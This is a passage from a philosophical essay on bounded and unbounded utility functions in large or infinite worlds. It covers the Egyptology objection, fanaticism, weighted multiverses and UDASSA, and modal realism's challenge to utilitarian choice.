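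The first and third rows agree because a weight of 1/2 enters the arithmetic the same way as a probability of 1/2. Yudkowsky doubts he would treat the two cases alike. Wei Dai, the commenter who offered him the one-dollar bet, asked him to imagine living in many universes at once, a small fraction of which will end in five years. Someone offers to kill him now in those universes in exchange for giving him a googolplex more years in a similar fraction of extremely long-lived ones. Yudkowsky would accept. He then considered a single reality that was equally likely to end in five years or to last a googolplex years. The offer is to destroy it now in the first case and extend it enormously in the second. He said he would probably accept that too, but he "wouldn't leap at it".

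He suggested that he might be measuring each possible reality by the fraction of its achievable value that it achieves. One reader replied that you can't tell from a complete history of a universe what was achievable in it, since that depends on which events count as choices. Two altruists with the same values but different amounts of power could also come into conflict, because they would measure against different maximums.

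### A multiverse as a single candidate

Standard decision theory fits the first reading best. Savage defined a state of the world as a description that leaves out nothing relevant, and an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's desires are about propositions, and the most detailed propositions describe whole worlds. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, adopts Savage's structure and defines an outcome as a history that includes every morally relevant event. If the true history contains a trillion universes, they are all part of one outcome, and the agent assigns that outcome one utility.

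This reading supports the multiverse objection. An agent that gives any probability to a multiverse needs a utility for it, even if nobody can reach the other universes. A bounded function can assign one, but the contents of those universes then affect which gambles the agent accepts.

Suppose an agent's utility is U(*T*) = *T*/(*T* + 10), where *T* is the total welfare in reality. The agent can add 1 unit for certain or take a 1% chance of adding 200. If the total starts at 0, the certain unit raises expected utility by 0.091 and the gamble raises it by 0.0095, so the agent takes the certain unit. If the total starts at a million, the certain unit raises expected utility by about 10^−11 and the gamble by about 2×10^−11, so the agent gambles. The agent prefers the gamble whenever the starting total is above 188 units.

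To choose correctly, this agent has to know whether the rest of history contains more than 188 units of welfare. Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit raised a similar difficulty in the early 1980s for the view that we should maximise average welfare. On that view, whether to have a child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their lives are part of the average. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, applies this Egyptology objection to gambles. He proposes that adding the same amount of value to every possible result of two gambles should never change which gamble is better. The agent in the example breaks this rule, because what it ought to do today would change if an archaeologist revised the value of ancient Egypt from 150 units to 250.

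A person might follow the rule but refuse gambles with a very small chance of winning for some other reason. For example, they might never give up one certain unit of value for a 1% chance of a prize, however large. Wilkinson shows that Egypt can still be a problem for them if they are unsure how much value it contained. When that uncertainty is wide, one extra unit barely changes the chance that history's total value reaches any given level, but a 1% chance of a vast prize can change it more. If the uncertainty has a suitable shape and a spread of more than about 100 units, and the prize is big enough, the gamble stochastically dominates the certain unit once the person includes Egypt's value in both options.

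The person must then take the gamble. But they would refuse it if they first found out exactly what had happened in Egypt, whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks this absurdity justifies accepting long shots, a policy he calls fanaticism and Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Yet Lin, whose utility function was unbounded, was in much the same position with her St. Petersburg ticket.

The background can also matter with an unbounded function. Wilkinson sets out an argument of Russell's that uses a single coin toss. Option H gives the St. Petersburg gamble if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Option T does the reverse. The two options offer the same chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good. The argument then adds a copy of H in a distant region, tied to the same coin.

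| Total value | Probability under H plus the distant H | Probability under T plus the distant H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

T is now clearly better, although neither option affects the distant region. Wilkinson responds by limiting his principle to backgrounds that are statistically independent of the agent's options, as events in ancient Egypt usually are. The coin case is then not a counterexample. Together with stochastic dominance, the limited principle still supports recklessness and nearly every strict preference that comes from maximising expected value. But it needs its own justification. A reckless agent can't use the obvious one, the infinite version of Savage's sure-thing principle, because Russell and Isaacs showed that it conflicts with recklessness.

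### What a vast background does to a bounded function

If the universe is big enough, an agent with a bounded utility function doesn't need to consult the archaeologist, because any plausible total for the rest of reality is so far above 188 units that new facts about Egypt make no difference.

The bound also no longer protects against long shots. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. On leading cosmological theories, the universe is vastly larger than the part we can observe, so anything humanity does would move the universe's total value along only a very short stretch of the curve. They conclude that a view with an upper limit on the value of the whole universe is linear for practical purposes.

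One thought experiment offers a choice between a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system and a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future, with extinction otherwise. There are about 20 billion galaxies within reach, so someone who counts value in proportion to resources takes the gamble. Many people find this fanatical and adopt a bounded view to avoid it. But if their bound is on the value of the whole universe, they take the gamble too.

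The same thing happens with the mugger's odds. In an otherwise empty world, an agent with the utility function *T*/(*T* + 10^10), where *T* is the number of happy lives, values one certain life about 10^90 times as much as a 10^−100 chance of 10^122 lives. If 10^130 happy lives already exist in other universes, the same agent values the gamble about 10^22 times as much as the certain life, as would an agent that counts lives equally.

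*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* proves similar results for theories of population. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1 each. We can raise them all to 2, or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. An average utilitarian raises the existing people, however many new ones we could create, because creating people always leaves the average below 1.5. But suppose a further 10^15 people, whom neither option affects, also have an average welfare of 1. Each new person then adds about half as much to the overall average as raising one existing person does, so the average utilitarian prefers to create new people once there are more than about 20 billion of them. For any given pair of options, a large enough finite background population therefore leads average utilitarians to choose by adding up welfare above the background average.

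### Counting only the difference one makes

An agent can keep the bounded function's protection against long shots by applying the function to the difference that it or humanity makes and leaving out the background. This fits Sandberg and Manheim's insistence that only what a decision can affect is at stake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. For example, suppose an agent scores a gain of *x* units as *x*/(*x* + 1) and a loss of *x* units as −*x*/(*x* + 1). The rest of the universe contains 0, 1 or 2 units of value, each with probability 1/3. An act would add 3 units in the first case and remove 1 unit in either of the others. Without the act, the possible totals are 0, 1 and 2. With it, they are 3, 0 and 1, so the act improves the prospects of the whole universe by replacing a one-third chance of 2 with a one-third chance of 3. Yet because the agent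 ignores the value in the rest of the universe, it scores the act at (0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3, or about −0.08, and refuses.

Combining good and bad raises another problem. Using *x*/(*x* + 1) again, suppose one future contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another contains 5 units of good and no bad. If the agent subtracts the bad from the good before applying the function, the first future scores higher, at 0.9 to 0.83. If the agent applies the function to the good and the bad separately and then subtracts, the first scores only 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41, while the second still scores 0.83.

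Moorhouse and MacAskill find both methods troubling. Suppose a utopia around one star has half the maximum possible value. If the agent bounds goods and bads separately and then subtracts, a single solar system's worth of bad things cancels at least half the value of a civilisation that fills every reachable galaxy. If it subtracts before applying the bound, a million galaxies of good and a million galaxies of bad cancel out, and adding one utopia around one star makes the whole future mostly great. They think the least implausible bounded view is perhaps to subtract afterwards and put no limit on how bad things can get. An agent with that view can still take gambles with a tiny chance of preventing suffering.

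### Universes with weights

On the second reading, all the universes exist and the agent divides its concern among them. Dai proposed a version of this in his exchange with Yudkowsky. He assumed Tegmark's largest multiverse and gave each mathematical structure a measure, which he described as its fraction of all mathematics. This measure might halve with each extra bit in the structure's definition. A perfectly utopian universe would add its whole measure to the agent's utility, and a completely dystopian one would add nothing. If the agent cares about people individually, the result resembles average utilitarianism, except that people are weighted by their measure instead of equally.

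In symbols, the agent maximises

V = *w*₁U₁ + *w*₂U₂ + *w*₃U₃ + …,

where U₁ is the value of the first universe, *w*₁ is its weight, and so on. If the weights add up to 1 and no universe is worth more than some number *M*, then V can't exceed *M*, however many universes there are. Both conditions are necessary for this guarantee. V was infinite for the quantum branches with St. Petersburg prizes, because their values had no common limit. It is also infinite for infinitely many universes worth 1 each if they have equal positive weights.

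A related proposal, UDASSA, gives weights to moments of experience instead of universes. The name stands for "universal distribution", which is de Blanc's universal prior, plus "absolute self-selection assumption", which concerns observers. Hal Finney and Christiano have described it. Roughly, a moment's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that identifies it. Such a program has to describe a universe and specify where in it the moment occurs.

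A commenter asked why this should keep utility bounded, since a single moment might be arbitrarily blissful, and an agent might care about the number of paper clips instead of anyone's experiences. The respondent conceded that utility is unbounded again if moments can be arbitrarily good. An agent that cared about paper clips would have to add up their measure instead of counting them. The weights therefore limit how much the number of things can add to total utility, but the claim that each thing has limited value still needs an argument. That argument may be easier to make for a moment of experience than for a universe, because a brain of fixed size has finitely many states.

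In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy constructs a utility function that an agent could apply to any universe. She represents each universe as an infinite string of zeros and ones and weights the strings with a universal prior. Her example is an agent that wants gliders, which are small moving patterns in the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. An agent inside the game could count the gliders it can influence, giving later ones less weight. To let the agent care about gliders in any universe, Kosoy reads every string as a history of the grid, penalises cells that break the rules, and rewards gliders among the cells that follow them. The agent then looks for places where the game occurs in the physical universe and tries to make gliders there. Kosoy expects human values to have a similar form, with a person's inborn picture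 of people and their feelings in place of the grid.

Kosoy requires the function to be bounded so that the weighted sum converges. De Blanc's theorem shows that any function a computer could calculate must be bounded for this to happen. A bound doesn't remove every problem with infinity, though. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it ever presses a certain button and 0 if it never does. At every moment it can wait without losing anything, so it may wait forever and get 0. She adds a condition that excludes such functions. Histories in which the agent presses the button later and later are all worth 1, and they approach the history in which it never does. The condition requires that limiting history to be worth at least 1.

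Kosoy says that we can take her universes to exist together or to be rival candidates for the one real universe, as the matching rows of the two-universe example suggest. She adds in the discussion below the essay that we can treat only the product of weight and utility as meaningful. Suppose the *n*th universe has a weight of 1/2^*n* and a utility between 0 and 1. We can change the weight to 3/4^*n* and multiply the utility by 2^*n*/3. The new weights still add up to 1 and each universe contributes what it did before, so the agent makes the same choices, but its utility function is now unbounded. If the weights only express how much the agent cares about each universe, whether the function is bounded depends partly on how we describe the agent. The total that all the universes could contribute is finite under either description.

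Probabilities are less flexible because evidence constrains them. The source of the weights therefore matters on the second reading, and Dai came to doubt the ones Kosoy uses. Kosoy had argued that some penalty on remote places is necessary, since Boltzmann brains would otherwise dominate the sum. Dai agreed, but asked why it should be this penalty. In a universe with endless time, it gives far more importance to what happens 3↑↑↑3 seconds after the beginning than to what happens at most other times of similar size, only because that number has a short name. Kosoy suggested picturing reality as a universal computer running on random input, whose output would more often contain stretches of history that are simple to locate. Dai asked how anyone could know that reality is like this, which computer it uses, and why only the output should matter and not the calculations inside the computer.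 He thought complexity-based weights were plausible mainly because nobody had a good alternative.

An impartial person would naturally use equal weights instead. *A system of infinite ethics* comes close to this by asking how satisfied someone could expect to be if they were born into a universe without knowing who they would become. Each person's satisfaction lies between 0 and 1, so the value of any universe does too. A commenter objected that nobody can pick a person at random, with equal chances, from an infinite population. Suppose each person in one infinite universe had an independent 99.9% chance of being happy, and each person in another had an independent 99.9% chance of being unhappy. Both universes would almost certainly contain infinitely many happy and infinitely many unhappy people, so rearranging the people in one could turn it into the other. Ranking the first universe higher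 therefore requires more information than the numbers of happy and unhappy people. Weights based on location or simplicity add such information, but they make some people matter more than others for reasons unrelated to their welfare.

### How much more a larger universe matters

Christiano's view directly limits how much a universe's size matters. He thinks a universe of 10^30 people might matter twice as much as one of 10^20, not 10^10 times as much, and that the ratio might even be 1.000001 or exactly 1.

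He suggests that thinking about copies helps show the appeal. A universe of 10^20 people could be repeated 10^10 times. The instruction to repeat it is short, so the larger universe is not much less probable than the smaller one. If importance grew in proportion to population, universes repeated 3↑↑↑3 times would already outweigh both. Repeating one of those another 10^10 times would again take only a short instruction, so no size would matter most.

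UDASSA leads to a similar conclusion. Picking one person out of *N* similar people takes about log₂(*N*) bits, which gives each a weight roughly proportional to 1/*N*. All *N* together then weigh about as much as one person alone in an equally simple universe.

The drawback of the view is that each life counts for less in a larger universe. If a universe with 10^10 times as many people matters only twice as much, each person in it counts for one five-billionth as much as a person in the smaller one. Suppose an agent thinks the two sizes are equally likely and can either save one person if the universe is small or save a million people if it is large. The million people count for 0.0002 of a person in the small universe, so the agent should choose the first option, even though nobody in the large universe is any less happy or conscious.

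Correlated choices reduce this problem. If the large universe consists of 10^10 copies of the small one, and the copies of the agent all decide alike, then saving one person here means that 10^10 people are saved across the large universe. At one five-billionth each, those rescues count for 2 in total. The agent can therefore care about the people around it without first finding out how large the universe is. A causal decision theorist counts only the local rescue, so for them the problem remains in full.

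Christiano doesn't expect everyone to share his preferences. Someone else might think that for every universe, there is a larger one that matters far more. Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance that such a person can never make their preferences consistent.

### If everything possible exists

The third reading removes the choice, because if every mathematical structure exists, no action changes which structures there are. Soares suggests, as one of several guesses, that we might then say "utility is a number, not a function". The number would describe how good the whole mathematical multiverse is. A function would also have to score multiverses in which mathematics had turned out differently, and he doubts there are any.

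Philosophers had already argued about a similar question because of David Lewis's modal realism. According to this theory, every way a world could be is the way some world is, and all these worlds are as real as ours, though nothing in one can affect another. *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds* (Bricker 2014) explains that Lewis believed in these worlds because they make philosophy simpler, for instance by turning claims about what is possible into claims about what happens in some world.

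Robert Adams asked in 1974 what would be wrong with bringing about evils if they would occur in some other world anyway. Mark Heller developed the worry in 2003 with a character, Roz, who can easily row out and save a drowning child. If modal realism is true, then when Roz saves the child, a counterpart of hers in another world fails to save one, and when Roz doesn't, a counterpart does. The total number of rescues is the same either way, so modal realism seems to imply that she need not save the child.

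Lewis agreed that nobody can change the total. He wrote that it is "futile to want the entire system of worlds to satisfy a condition", because that system could not have been different. But he thought most wants and duties are about ourselves, and said that evils in other worlds "aren't your evils". Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, compares this to a lottery. Someone who hopes to win isn't comforted by knowing that somebody will win anyway, because they want to win it themselves.

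Lewis thought this was a problem only for a very pure kind of utilitarian, who wants to maximise total good regardless of who has it and where. In *Reply to McMichael*, he calls it a strange doctrine that only the total balance of good and evil matters. That is a fair answer for him, but the utilitarians he set aside are the most likely to want an unbounded utility function. If they accept the third reading, they lose their reason to do anything. They can recover it by giving special importance to their own world, but then they would have to give up the impartiality that made them count every life equally.

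Cresswell has a similar worry about Lewis's answer, which resembles the claim that we are responsible only for our own poor. His own answer is that, if modal realism is correct, "my counterpart saves the child in another world" means only "I could have saved the child". Roz is to blame precisely because she could have saved the child. A rescue in another world doesn't make up for the drowning, just as the mere possibility of a rescue wouldn't.

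This reply doesn't apply to a physical multiverse, whose regions are parts of the actual world. Heller also imagined two rescuers on different planets whose brains contain paired electrons, so that exactly one of them will save the child in front of her. Cresswell accepts that a real case like this could affect what someone ought to do. But ordinary infinite space doesn't pair each lifeguard with someone who does the opposite. Near-copies mostly make the same choice, so the proportion of lifeguards who swim out can still depend on how people like them decide, even though the number who do is infinite either way.

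Kosoy's agents can still choose even though every string of zeros and ones exists. They use updateless decision theory, a non-causal theory proposed by Dai, which treats the agent's choice as the output of a program. The agent doesn't yet know what its program will output, so it compares the weighted sums it would expect under different outputs. A follow-up essay, *The Role of Physics in UDT*, argues that discovering a theory of physics lets the agent approximate this calculation. However, only one output is mathematically possible, so the agent has to consider what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Soares doubts that such alternatives make sense. If they don't, an agent in Tegmark's multiverse has only a single value for the whole multiverse, not a utility function that ranks alternatives.

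Soares accepts using probabilities and utilities to decide whether to go to a shop that may be out of milk, but he suspects that problems arise when we treat an entire mathematical universe as the same kind of outcome as "I come home with milk". Savage also knew that people make decisions with simplified "small worlds" instead of complete descriptions. If Soares is right, unbounded utility might cause no contradictions for an agent that considers only outcomes on an everyday scale.

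Christiano objects to avoiding a paradox by ruling out the cases that cause it. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then discovers that B can never happen. Their remaining preferences are consistent, but he thinks they should still distrust the intuitions that produced the cycle, because reliable intuitions would have been consistent about B as well. He would make an exception if the intuitions had been responding to the fact that B was impossible. But he doubts that his own willingness to take a 1% risk to double the size of the world reflects any hidden knowledge of how large a world can be.
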